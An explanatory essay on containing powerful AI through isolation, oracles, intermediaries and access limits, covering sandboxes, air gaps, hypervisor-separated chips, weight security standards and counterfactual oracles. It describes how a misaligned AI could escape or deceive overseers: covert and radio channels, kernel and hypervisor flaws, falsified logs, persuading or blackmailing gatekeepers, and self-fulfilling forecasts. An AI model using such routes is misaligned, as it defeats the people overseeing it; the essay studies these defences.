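# Physical and organizational distance from powerful AI as a safety measure

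## What keeping an AI at a distance means

Keeping an AI at a distance means using safety measures that limit what the system can reach without changing its aims. Some of these limits are physical, such as using a computer with no network cable. Others are software restrictions or rules about who gets an account. Together, the limits form the system's boundary. A channel is any route, intended or not, by which information or effects cross that boundary.

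The measures address a problem that arises when a developer has built an AI system so capable that its own staff cannot vouch for it. The system may be misaligned, meaning that it has aims, or acts in ways, that the developer did not intend and would not approve. The developer still has to decide what, if anything, the system may access, such as the internet, the company's code, customers' email or a laboratory robot. It has to make some decision about access before it has test results to justify one, because testing requires running the system. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by James Babcock, Janos Kramar and Roman Yampolskiy, points out that once a system matches or exceeds human intelligence, testing it may itself be unsafe.

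Proposals for distance take four forms, all of them familiar from ordinary life.

Isolation cuts a system off from everything except a few chosen channels. Schools do this with exam laptops, which run only the test software and have their wireless switched off. An AI isolated this way is "in a box." If its computer has no network connection to the outside, the computer is air-gapped. A gatekeeper is a person who decides what the AI receives and which of its outputs anyone uses.

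An AI in an advisory role can make recommendations but cannot act on them. A satnav, for example, recommends a left turn, and the driver decides whether to take it. An AI that is only permitted to answer questions is called an oracle, a design that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed in 2012. An agent, by contrast, pursues goals by taking actions itself, such as running code or sending messages.

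Intermediaries stand between a powerful AI and the world, and check, translate or carry out its output. Similarly, a pharmacist, who has different training from the doctor, reads a prescription before filling it. For an AI, the intermediary might be a weaker and better understood model, or ordinary software.

Restricting an AI system to certain organizations limits who may use or test it, regardless of what the system is connected to. Explosives are restricted in a similar way, so a licensed quarry company can buy them but a member of the public can't.

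Developers can combine four forms of distance: isolating a model, limiting it to giving advice, checking its output, and restricting who can use it. A company might run a model in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment for a model's code or actions), screen its output with a second model, and give access to a dozen vetted customers. Each form fails in a different way. Isolation fails if the model gets a network connection, and limiting a model to advice fails if people follow the advice without checking it. Output checks fail if the reviewer approves everything without scrutiny. Access restrictions fail if an approved user lets the model leak, or if someone without approval builds a similar one.

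### Limiting abilities and shaping aims

All four forms are types of capability control, which limits what an AI can do. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished this from motivation selection, which shapes an AI's goals. *Superintelligence 13*, part of a reading-group guide to the book, lists the main kinds of capability control. Boxing confines the system, stunting restricts its faculties or information, and tripwires shut it down if it crosses some line in a hidden test. Incentive methods make cooperation benefit the system. Distance is mostly boxing, extended to include people and organizations. Unlike stunting, which weakens a model wherever it runs, boxing may leave its abilities intact.

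In the framework of Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, an AI goes rogue when its best rogue option is better, by its own values, than its best cooperative one. Training can change those values, while option control holds them fixed and changes which options are available. The available options depend on the AI's capabilities and on its surroundings, both local (such as the security inside a laboratory) and broader (such as how well the rest of the world would cope if something got out).

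This approach is attractive because a developer can restrict a system without knowing what it wants, and nobody can yet read an AI's aims off its internals with much confidence. The weakness, in Carlsmith's account, is that a sufficiently advanced AI might use strategies that humans could not anticipate or could not recognize in progress. He considers option control most promising for systems short of superintelligence, and expects that developers of anything beyond that will likely also need a mature science of motivation. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) had taken much the same position, that containment is not a long-term solution but lets people test and develop systems whose aims they are still working on.

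In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) use a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use for nuclear plants to show which failures must coincide to cause an accident. Their catastrophe requires six conditions: superintelligence is possible, somebody builds the AI that grows into it, containment fails, human attempts to make its goals safe fail, the AI does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it. Because all six are necessary, either effective containment or safe goals would prevent the catastrophe, even if the other safeguard failed.

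An AI with bad aims has a reason to try to get past the boundary around it, so bad aims and boundary failure are not independent. Multiplying their overall probabilities can therefore understate the risk. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the aims are bad one time in ten and the boundary fails one time in ten. If the two were independent, the chance of catastrophe would be one in a hundred. If the boundary fails half the time against a system with bad aims, the chance is one in twenty.

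Barrett and Baum also acknowledge in a footnote that confinement might not improve safety. They cite Goertzel and Pitt's argument that connecting an AI to the world could, in some circumstances, make it safer.

### From confined programs to confined AI

The engineering problem is older than most worries about superintelligence. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer on a shared computer who runs somebody else's program on private data, such as a firm that feeds its payroll to a tax calculator written by a stranger. If the program does the job badly, the customer at least has wrong answers as evidence. But the program may do the job perfectly while secretly passing the payroll to its owner, and the customer will generally never know. The confinement problem is how to constrain a program so that it cannot leak the data it is given.

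Denying the program access to other people's files does not solve it, because a running program leaves so many traces. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel:

- Storage channels are places where the program can write something for its owner to read later, such as a temporary file.
- Legitimate channels are ones the program has to use anyway. His example was the bill: the owner must receive a copy, and the amount can carry a message.
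- Covert channels are "those not intended for information transfer at all", such as the program's effect on the load of the machine.

The load example shows why the last kind is so awkward. A program that works the machine hard, eases off and then works it hard again changes how fast everything else on the computer runs, and a second program can pick up the pattern by watching performance. The signal is noisy and may be very slow. Yet with suitable coding it gets through reliably however faint it is, Lampson noted, provided the effect is not zero. (Security engineers have since stretched the term "covert channel" to cover storage as well.)

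His simplest remedy was total isolation, in which a confined program could not call any other program. He judged this "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. His more workable rules let the customer determine what the program puts into each legitimate or covert channel, and have the operating system enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk activity. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarize a 1975 response by Steven Lipner, who concluded that closing the storage and legitimate channels adds little overhead, but closing the covert one slows the system unreasonably.

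A customer who can tolerate some leakage has the easier option of capping it. Lampson estimated that a bill in a restricted format could leak only a few bits or tens of bits. Ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 messages, which is enough for a prearranged signal but far too little to leak a payroll. Capping still requires knowing which channels exist, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find them all in even a moderately complex system.

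In Lampson's setting, the adversary was the program's owner, who used the program as an instrument. When the program is a misaligned AI, the suspected adversary is the program itself, and its owner is trying to confine it. The concern also widens from leaked data to effects of any kind, and the program may look for channels that nobody built into it. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) extends Lampson's setting from programs that someone specified to agents that learned their behaviour and act strategically. A survey, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), restates Lampson's rules for advanced AI almost word for word, and counts control over the exchange of information as part of confinement, alongside physical restriction.

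In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) reported a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler to restrict superhuman machines with rules or physical confinement, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, able to communicate only in limited ways with masters who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the masters would be nearly two years for the prisoner, which is ample time to devise "helpful advice" that would also lead to the prisoner's release.

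In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put the dispute as a dialogue. One speaker suggests sealed hardware with a single channel to the original programmers. The other allows that this might work for an AI less intelligent than people, and otherwise replies: "Humans are not secure." (Yudkowsky also ran two role-played games that year to press the point, and called the results strictly anecdotal.)

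In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers described the purest form of the idea, a "leakproof singularity" in which machine intelligence develops inside a simulated world that people can observe but nothing can leave. He concluded that this ideal is unattainable, because observing the AI already lets information out and an AI that affected nobody would be useless. He still thought an approximation was worth having for early systems. In response, *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) defined an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem", echoing Lampson's confinement problem, and proposed a protocol that might delay the harm while people enjoyed some of the benefit, which is a modest goal but probably the right one.

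*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) gives a stricter version of Chalmers's point about usefulness. It defines a contained machine as one that gives away no classified information, either during its computation or through its output. Under complete imprisonment, all information about the real world counts as classified, so a completely contained machine cannot help with any real problem. Useful containment must therefore deliberately let some information through.

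### Counting harm by three routes

Because of that hole, the strength of the wall cannot settle whether distance makes anyone safer. Harm can arrive by three routes.

Harm can cross the boundary when the AI causes it directly through a channel that the developer left open or overlooked. This includes harm from software that carries out the AI's output automatically, since no person chose to act.

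Harm can come through people who act on the AI's output, even when the barrier around the AI has no flaw. For example, a manager might follow a bad recommendation. Bloom and Multicore observe in *AI Boxing (Containment)* that merely showing an AI's text to humans poses some risk. Vinge's prisoner gets out this way, and so does any AI that persuades its gatekeeper to open the box.

Harm can also come from AIs that others run without such limits. Vinge predicted that built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly inferior to unrestricted versions, and that competition would favour the more dangerous ones. *Superintelligence 13* raises the same concern about boxing, stunting and tripwires, which may only hold a system back until someone less careful overtakes it with an unconstrained one. It adds that this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI might be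 almost as useful as an unconstrained one, or useful enough to bring about a more stable situation.

To compare the routes, give each an expected harm, meaning the chance of a bad event multiplied by its size, added up over all the events that might come that way. The total is then a plain sum:

total risk = harm across the boundary + harm through people + harm from others' AIs

Distance reduces risk if total risk falls. If one term shrinks and the others together grow by the same amount, distance has only moved the risk, which is called risk transfer. The numbers below are invented and use arbitrary units of expected harm per year.

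| Route (invented numbers) | No distance | Distance, risk falls | Distance, risk moves | Distance, risk rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the boundary | 60 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Through people who act on the output | 20 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| From AIs that others run without such limits | 20 | 25 | 35 | 55 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 100 | 120 |

In all three cases with distance, the boundary removes three quarters of the harm that used to cross it, so an inspector who looked only at the boundary would rate all three developers the same. The cases differ in what happens outside it. Where the risk only moves, staff trust the boundary and check the AI's advice less carefully, and some customers leave for a rival with fewer limits. More customers leave in the case where the risk rises.

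Isolation does not necessarily increase the harms in the lower rows. A developer that seals a model well also makes it harder to steal, and a stolen copy would run without the limits, so good isolation could reduce the harm from others' AIs. But the harms in the lower rows are harder to measure than those in the top row. A breach of the boundary may leave a log entry, while harm from bad advice looks much like harm from any other bad decision, and a rival's AI runs on machines that the developer never sees. An estimate based on whatever is easiest to measure will tend to include the fall in the top row and miss any rise in the lower ones.

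## The case for physical and network isolation

Isolation is meant to reduce the harm that an AI causes directly across its boundary, which is the top row of that sum. Advocates have good reasons to start there.

One argument for isolation is that it needs no theory of the AI's mind. *The AGI Containment Problem* illustrates why this matters with a very capable AI that learns to get high scores at Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them skip levels or even run their own code. An AI that pursued only its score would treat these bugs as part of the game. It might then treat flaws in the computer running the game the same way, and end up with its own code on somebody's server. The AI in this example isn't malicious, and nobody foresaw what it would do, but a barrier between the game and the server could still stop it.

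Isolation also relies on mature engineering, while methods for shaping an AI's aims are still unproven. Banks, armies and intelligence agencies have spent decades keeping untrusted programs and people away from what they need to protect. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a plan by the American research institute RAND, concludes that proven technologies are already enough to build data centers that run AI models under very tight security.

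And isolation buys time to test. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, makes a related point with some arithmetic. If an AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic error each time somebody uses it, and people use it only 1,000 times, there is about a 90 percent chance that the error never happens. So safeguards don't have to be perfect if they only have to last through a limited number of uses. (The sum treats every use as an equal and separate gamble. A misaligned AI that waited for a good opportunity wouldn't behave like that.)

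### Layers of isolation, from software to walls

A coding agent writes and runs programs for its user. Without isolation, it has the user's permissions, so it can read any file and reach any website that the user can. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, reports anecdotal evidence that most people who use such agents run them without a sandbox.

The lightest layer is a process sandbox. The operating system runs the agent as an ordinary program but limits what it can access, perhaps to a single project folder. That keeps the agent from deleting family photos or reading saved passwords. However, programs inside and outside the sandbox still share one kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to files, memory and devices, so a flaw in the kernel can let the agent escape. The sandbox also can't control actions carried out elsewhere.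 *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that sandboxing works only if it covers every relevant effect. IronClaw, an agent system the paper describes, confines the tools it calls directly but not those it reaches through a separate server.

A virtual machine gives the agent a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor runs the simulation and allocates the real hardware's resources. An agent that takes over this operating system controls only the simulated machine. It also lacks the low-level access to the real machine with which it might alter the firmware (the software built into the hardware) and so survive a reset. The agent can still attack the hypervisor and whatever the virtual machine shares with its host. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of software flaws for their 2017 guidelines and found that every major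 virtualization and sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years.

An agent inside a secure virtual machine can still send email if the machine has an ordinary internet connection. One safeguard is to block outbound traffic by default and allow connections only to destinations on an approved list. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in OpenShell, Nvidia's system for running agents. A supervisor program checks each connection against a list the user has written. It also holds the user's passwords and keys, and adds them only to requests it has approved. The agent therefore can't send files to an address of its own choosing, but it can misuse an approved one. If the list includes a code-sharing site, the agent can post anything there that the site accepts. Approving sites only for reading doesn't fully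 solve the problem, because, as Turchin notes, using the internet means constantly sending commands to it.

An air gap removes the network connection, so the AI can't send data to the internet and remote attackers can't get in. It has two weak points, though. Developers sometimes create an unplanned connection to get around a technical problem. Computers also give off radio signals that vary with what they are computing, so a program could in principle signal to a receiver outside the room.

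Metal enclosures around the machines block radio signals. Guards, entrances that admit one person at a time, and a rule against working alone make it harder to bring in a disk or leave with one. With these measures in place, the main remaining channels are the ones the developer chose, usually text on a screen and the staff who read it.

### What a container has to do

Keeping the AI in is only part of the job, because a developer who is buying time to test also needs test results that mean something. *The AGI Containment Problem* lists six requirements for an AI container:

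- It blocks every channel that the developer did not intend, including radio interference and deleted files that are still on a disk.
- It protects logs and debugging information, so that researchers see what the AI actually computed and not what the AI would like them to see.
- It supports tripwires, which the AI can neither remove nor examine in detail.
- It makes runs reproducible, so that the same inputs give the same result and researchers can study an odd one.
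- It allows a reset that returns the hardware to a clean state.
- It keeps experiments that share hardware from passing information to one another.

An air gap helps with unintended channels but does almost nothing to meet the other five requirements for AI containment listed by Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy. For example, an AI on a computer with no network cable could still falsify its own logs, and a developer who trusted those logs might then connect it to the internet. In 2016 no available software met all six requirements, though the three researchers believed that a combination of existing tools and a few new components could.

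Babcock and colleagues sorted containment into light, medium and heavy by how much it burdens developers, since that affects how much containment they will accept. Light containment, such as firewalls, sandboxes and virtual machines, takes about as much effort as adopting a new software library. Medium containment noticeably slows the work, for instance by requiring specialized hardware or preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment severely limits the AI's usefulness, for instance by restricting its output to a few yes/no answers. Babcock and colleagues thought light containment was unlikely to hold a superintelligence and heavy containment was unlikely to survive competition between developers, so a lot depends on whether medium containment works.

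The guidelines also recommend hiding information from the AI. A system that has never seen a manual for its own container, or a book on negotiation, knows less that could help it escape, and researchers control everything that a contained AI learns from. This advice was reasonable for the game-playing systems of the time, but it is much harder to follow with a language model, whose training text may well include both.

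Their more durable advice is to assume that every component has flaws and to layer components of different kinds. Two process sandboxes are likely to share the same weaknesses, but an AI in a process sandbox inside a virtual machine on a computer with no network would have to get past three different kinds of barrier. If the outer layers have alarms, developers might notice a partial breach and shut the system down before the breach is complete.

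### How far layers multiply

Turchin extends the idea of stacked defences to four levels, modelled on a nuclear power plant. The first is a design that fails safely, like a reactor that cannot explode like a bomb. The second is a set of circuit breakers that halt the AI when it starts improving itself or turning against its operators, just as emergency rods stop the reaction when detectors find too many neutrons. The third is isolation from the outside world, which corresponds to the barriers around the reactor. The fourth is a set of remedies for an AI that has already got out, such as signatures that antivirus software could search for, and it corresponds to the plant's exclusion zone and iodine tablets for the neighbours.

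He puts more trust in the first two levels than in isolation. If developers need the box, he writes, they have most likely failed already, and he guesses that it would stop a malevolent AI about one time in ten. He finds some hope in combining independent layers, because the chance that all of them fail shrinks with each one added. Four layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail only once in 10,000. Thirty independent layers that each fail nine times in ten would all fail only about 4 percent of the time.

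The assumption that the layers fail independently is weak. Turchin reports an objection, which he attributes to Yudkowsky, that a sufficiently capable agent will get through every stage or find a way around all of them. Safety engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail at once for a shared reason. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 20 chance that the AI is capable enough to defeat all four layers. The overall chance of failure is then slightly more than 1 in 20, about 500 times the 1 in 10,000 calculated by assuming independence. A fifth layer of the same sort would hardly change it.

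Turchin accepts much of this. He expects multilevel containment to help with systems up to roughly human ability but to fail against superintelligence, so he would use it mainly to keep those systems from becoming superintelligent. He also acknowledges that the comparison with nuclear plants fails once an AI escapes. Radioactive contamination weakens with distance and time, while an escaped AI could gain resources and grow.

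### Redesigning the hardware

One easily overlooked shared cause of failure is the processor itself. On an ordinary processor, a hypervisor and the program it confines run on the same circuits and use the same small, fast memories. Each leaves traces there that can reveal what the other has been doing, much like the changing load on Lampson's shared computer. In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) consider that unacceptable when the confined program is an AI that might study its own container to find a way out. They propose a different chip, because the leak is in the hardware and a more carefully written hypervisor would not fix it.

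A Guillotine processor has two sets of cores (the units that do the computing). Model cores run only the AI's code, and hypervisor cores run only the hypervisor. No wire leads from a model core to the hypervisor's memory, but wires do run in the other direction, so a hypervisor core can pause a model core, read its memory, run it one step at a time or cut its power. It can also lock the AI's program code so that the AI cannot rewrite itself while running.

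If the AI needs the network, a disk or a graphics processor, it leaves a request in memory that both sides can reach. A hypervisor core examines the request and, if it looks reasonable, carries it out and leaves the result in the same place. Strict separation also makes the hypervisor simpler, since it doesn't have to share a processor with the AI. Mickens and colleagues want the hypervisor's developers to prove mathematically that it is free of whole classes of bug, which is more realistic for a small program than for a large one.

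The design also includes switches outside the chip that act on cables and buildings. Its six levels of isolation, from loosest to strictest, are standard operation, restricted operation, a complete cut-off from the outside, powering everything down and disconnecting the cables, damaging the cables so that they must be replaced by hand, and destroying the machines by fire, flood or electromagnetic pulse. Seven administrators control the level. Loosening it takes five votes and tightening it takes three, so an AI that had won over four administrators could not loosen its isolation, and the other three could still shut it down. If the administrators' console and the hypervisor lose contact, the system powers itself off.

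The last layer is legal. Regulators would require dangerous models to run on such machines and would inspect the premises, much as inspectors check compliance with nuclear treaties. Operators who followed the rules might get some protection from liability.

The design is thorough, but it is still a proposal, and somebody would have to manufacture the chips. A bigger problem is that the AI still sends its outputs to the world under standard operation, and people or a program that detects misbehaviour must decide when to tighten the isolation. Mickens and colleagues sketch some possible detectors but otherwise don't specify how that program would work. Recognizing misbehaviour requires some understanding of what the AI is doing, which isolation was supposed to make unnecessary.

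A year and a half later, after several incidents in which agents escaped from containers and virtual machines, Abdollahi and colleagues built a more modest system called Airlock. It uses security features that one family of processor designs already includes to run the agent and its supervisor in separate virtual machines. The hardware keeps these apart from each other and from the host computer's operating system, so an agent that completely takes over its own virtual machine still doesn't control the supervisor, the approved list or the logs.

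On a small test board, the arrangement slowed file operations and short messages by less than 15 percent, though it cut network bandwidth by at least half. It provides medium containment at most, but these results suggest that a good deal of protection is practical without new chips. The two virtual machines still share a processor, so some covert channels remain. Airlock also doesn't guarantee protection against physical attacks, wrong or harmful answers, or misuse of services on the approved list.

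### Keeping thieves out and keeping the AI in

Much of the best recent work on isolation focuses on human adversaries. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examines how developers could stop someone from stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that encode what it can do. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without restrictions or monitoring. A summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, lists 38 distinct ways to attempt the theft and attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to nation-states.

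The study sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each stricter than the one below. From SL2 upwards, for example, copies of the weights stay on servers, not personal devices. From SL4, the model runs inside protected hardware. SL5 is for systems that could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

No company had to meet SL5 in 2024, and most of the work on how to meet it is recent. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a cross-industry task force of about 40 people that wanted to make SL5 possible for American AI companies within three years. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* called for a national effort with the same goal. By March 2026 the task force had a 100-person technical track and a first draft of a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) plans for an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working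 for years with up to $1 billion.

Their design uses nearly every layer described above. The company's research network is air-gapped and contains smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only approved and digitally signed code can run. The machines stand in shielded racks, in rooms that follow American rules for handling secret intelligence. A physical limit on how fast data can leave each enclave is meant to keep the weights inside even if everything else fails. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks, which, according to the draft, could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The hardware is also not quite ready. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, the isolation of the AI's memory still depends on a separate processor in the host computer.

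RAND's 2026 plan covers data centres that use trained models to answer questions. It relies on data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so the plan recommends these centres only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

A building like this would also keep a misaligned AI in to some extent, because a limit on outgoing data works the same way whether a spy or the AI is trying to send the weights out. The Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile of the task force's co-leader, includes containing loss-of-control risks among the task force's purposes, to buy time for alignment research. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat and expect many of the same defences to apply, but their first draft contains no measures specifically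 for it.

Despite that overlap, the two threats differ in important ways. A thief has to get in, whereas the AI already runs on the developer's most sensitive machines. The standard screens staff through interviews and background checks, which have no obvious equivalent for a model. And a thief has to take the weights out, but an AI may be able to do harm without moving them. A developer could therefore meet every requirement for protecting weights while its model gave bad advice to millions of customers through its normal service. Mickens and colleagues similarly criticize the 2024 study for covering theft but not the more general problem of confining a malicious AI.

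### Isolation in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to do serious harm in a particular setting. Six British industries use them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how AI developers could write one and rates the arguments they might use. It illustrates these arguments with a diamond and a robber. The diamond may be safe because the robber is a baby who can't walk yet, because the robber doesn't steal, or because the robber is in jail, as an isolated AI would be.

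The case for isolation requires that the AI can affect the world only through a small number of intended channels, and that it cannot cause a catastrophe through those channels. The argument also presupposes that the AI's weights are secure.

Clymer and colleagues rate the argument as strong on practicality, meaning that it needs no fundamental research and a leading AI company could do the work within a year. They also give it a strong rating for maximum strength, meaning that at its best it could reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level without any other argument.

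But they rate its scalability as weak. By scalability they mean how useful an AI can be before the argument stops applying to it. To earn a "moderate", an argument has to cover systems that could automate at least half of all cognitive work, by economic value, in one of the ten largest economies. Isolated systems can't do that, because most cognitive work involves dealing with the world. (One heading in the appendix does say "moderate", but the reason beneath it supports "weak".)

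An AI that keeps a company's accounts has to read bank records, write to suppliers about missing invoices and file the tax return. Each of these jobs needs a channel to the outside, and the developer has to show that nothing catastrophic can pass through each channel. At some point the AI has so much outside access that running it on an isolated machine is no longer much of an argument for its safety.

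The claim about catastrophe also gets harder to support as the AI becomes more capable, even if nobody adds a channel. The evidence for it comes from a red team, a group of people who look for ways an attacker could do harm despite the restrictions. The red team's failure is reassuring only if its members are about as good at this as the AI. Clymer and colleagues think a red team could keep up with moderately capable systems, since it knows the defences and can try repeatedly. They doubt it could keep up with an AI whose work human experts can't check.

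The argument for isolation is much weaker under current practice, because agents in 2026 routinely use their users' files, networks and passwords. It can still apply to a new model during its first tests, or to one that works on a narrow problem in a sealed laboratory, but not once the same model is deployed for tasks such as answering email.

### What a narrow channel stops

Thiergart and colleagues propose limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold a model. Suppose the limit were 10 megabytes a day, a figure invented here for illustration. RAND puts the weights of leading models in the terabytes. Copying out a model at the low end of that range, with one terabyte of weights, would take 100,000 days, or about 274 years.

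| What leaves | Size | Time at 10 megabytes a day |
|---|---|---|
| A complete copy of the model | 1 terabyte | about 274 years |
| A model the size of GPT-3, by Turchin's estimate | 175 gigabytes | about 48 years |
| A long book in plain text | 1 megabyte | about 2.4 hours |
| A piece of harmful advice | 200 bytes | under 2 seconds |

The protection against copying is very robust. Even if the AI or a thief compressed the model to a tenth of its size, the transfer would take 27 years, giving the developer a decent chance of noticing. The limit must stay small, though, because at 10 gigabytes a day the whole terabyte could be copied in 100 days.

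The limit does nothing to stop harmful advice. Two hundred bytes is roughly 35 English words, enough for the AI to recommend the wrong dose of a drug or tell an engineer that a faulty valve is fine. The daily allowance has room for 50,000 such messages. Tightening the limit doesn't help much, because any channel that can carry a useful answer can also carry a harmful one of the same length. Under heavy containment, which allows only yes/no answers, the AI would need 1,600 answers to spell out those 200 bytes, but it could do the same harm with a single false "yes" if the engineer asked whether the valve was safe.

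RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) finds that some techniques for improving AI systems can be passed to an outsider in a brief conversation. A developer could therefore keep its weights from being stolen and still lose the knowledge that would help someone else build a similar model.

Isolation therefore works well against harm that requires moving a lot of data or acting directly on outside systems. It can keep a model from copying itself out, greatly slow a thief, and stop a test that goes wrong from spreading to the company's other computers. For systems up to about human ability, with few channels and several different kinds of barrier, it may be the best protection available at short notice. It works poorly against harm that a person carries out using a short answer from the model, and nobody should rely on it to contain an AI that is better at finding flaws than the people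 who built the barriers.

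## The case for an AI that only answers questions

Isolation deliberately leaves one channel open to carry the AI's answers to people. Advocates of oracles focus on that channel and want to design the AI's training or rewards so that it has no reason to give a harmful answer.

Much of what people hope to get from a very capable AI is knowledge, such as which drug to test next or whether a bridge design is sound. A doctor can ask an AI about a tumour without giving it any control over the hospital. Someone also has to act on a wrong answer before it can do harm, which leaves a chance to catch the mistake.

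### Oracles and tools

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom set out the proposal in 2012 and considered physical, informational and motivational ways to control an oracle. Most of the physical controls isolate the oracle. The informational ones withhold knowledge from it, such as facts about the people who question it, and the motivational ones give it goals that leave it no reason to try to escape.

They did not think isolation would achieve much against an oracle with bad goals. Such an oracle might pretend to be benevolent, bribe or blackmail its operators, or give answers whose effects eventually led to its release. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

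Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, rejected this picture of a trapped mind. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012) he proposed "tool AI", with Google Maps as his model. Like an agent, a tool works out which action would best achieve some objective, but it then shows the user the result, the alternatives and their likely consequences instead of acting. Google Maps has no goal of getting its user to the airport, so it doesn't need to be confined.

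An AI that only answers questions would work the way most software already does, which is a point in its favour. A driver using route-planning software can check the route against a map, and everybody understands what "fastest" means. But a tool asked for a plan to halve a country's hospital deaths would have to search through far stranger options, and few readers could check the plan it displayed. They would depend on its summary of the consequences, so somebody would still have to train it to summarize honestly, even if it were called a tool.

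### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

Answering is still a way of acting, because people respond to answers. Suppose that a central bank asks an oracle whether a troubled bank will survive the year, and publishes the forecast. If nobody reads the forecast, or if it is "survive", the bank has a 20 percent chance of failing. If the forecast is "fail", depositors rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 90 percent. (The numbers are invented.)

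| Forecast | Does anybody read it? | Chance that the bank fails | Chance that the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Survive" | Yes | 20% | 80% |
| "Fail" | Yes | 90% | 90% |
| "Survive" | No | 20% | 80% |
| "Fail" | No | 20% | 20% |

If the developer rewards the oracle for being right, and people read every forecast, predicting that a bank will fail earns more reward than predicting that it will survive. So the oracle predicts failure, and the forecast causes a run that makes the bank fail. The oracle's containment is still intact, and its accuracy record looks excellent.

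Asking for a probability instead of a single word doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a forecast of 20 percent would reassure depositors enough to make the bank's chance of failure 20 percent, while a forecast of 90 percent would alarm them enough to make it 90 percent. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so requiring accuracy doesn't determine which one the oracle gives.

A common scoring method even favours the forecast that causes the run. It penalizes a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. The average penalty is 0.16 for the 20 percent forecast and 0.09 for the 90 percent one, because a bank that is very likely to fail is easier to predict. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that a purely predictive AI could end up choosing among self-fulfilling prophecies,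 and that one that maximized its long-term accuracy might do well by making the world more predictable.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed two remedies and tested them against deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets its highest possible reward by escaping, and that at least one answer it could give would lead people to release it. An ordinary oracle in that position would give such an answer.

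Their counterfactual oracle breaks the link between influencing readers and earning a reward. Every so often, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic process then waits to see what happens and scores the answer. The rest of the time the oracle receives nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. In symbols,

reward = I × S

where I is 1 if the system erased the answer unread and 0 if people read it, and S is the accuracy score.

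Suppose the system erases one answer in 100, and S is 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one. In the bank example, "survive" now gets an average reward of 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008, and "fail" gets 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002. The oracle therefore answers "survive". Its power to start a run no longer helps it, because depositors never see the forecasts that can receive a reward. Persuading somebody to open the box doesn't help it either, because people read only answers that have already received a reward of zero.

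The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the difference with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the public read a forecast, the company made 70 percent of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would otherwise have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the public read a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for erased forecasts but not for published ones.

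Some inaccuracy of that kind is worth accepting. In the same example, a forecast of 10.5 would have come true, because 70 percent of 6 plus 60 percent of 10.5 is 10.5, so an oracle scored on published forecasts would have had an incentive to inflate the company's prospects that much. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. For example, a town that learns it will flood if nobody reads the forecast can build a levee.

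The design depends on real erasures, which are hard to accept in practice. A finance minister who had lost a forecast about a failing bank would probably want to ask another oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out. If the first oracle anticipated the second question, its best answer would depend on what the second oracle would tell the depositors, which would restore the influence that erasure was supposed to remove. The scoring process must also be safe from tampering, and so must the random draw, since an oracle rewarded only after an erasure could gain by causing one.

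*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the world model the AI uses for planning, so people can read every answer. But the developer has to be sure that the AI really plans with that model. This is much harder to check than whether a file was deleted, because it depends on the AI's internal workings.

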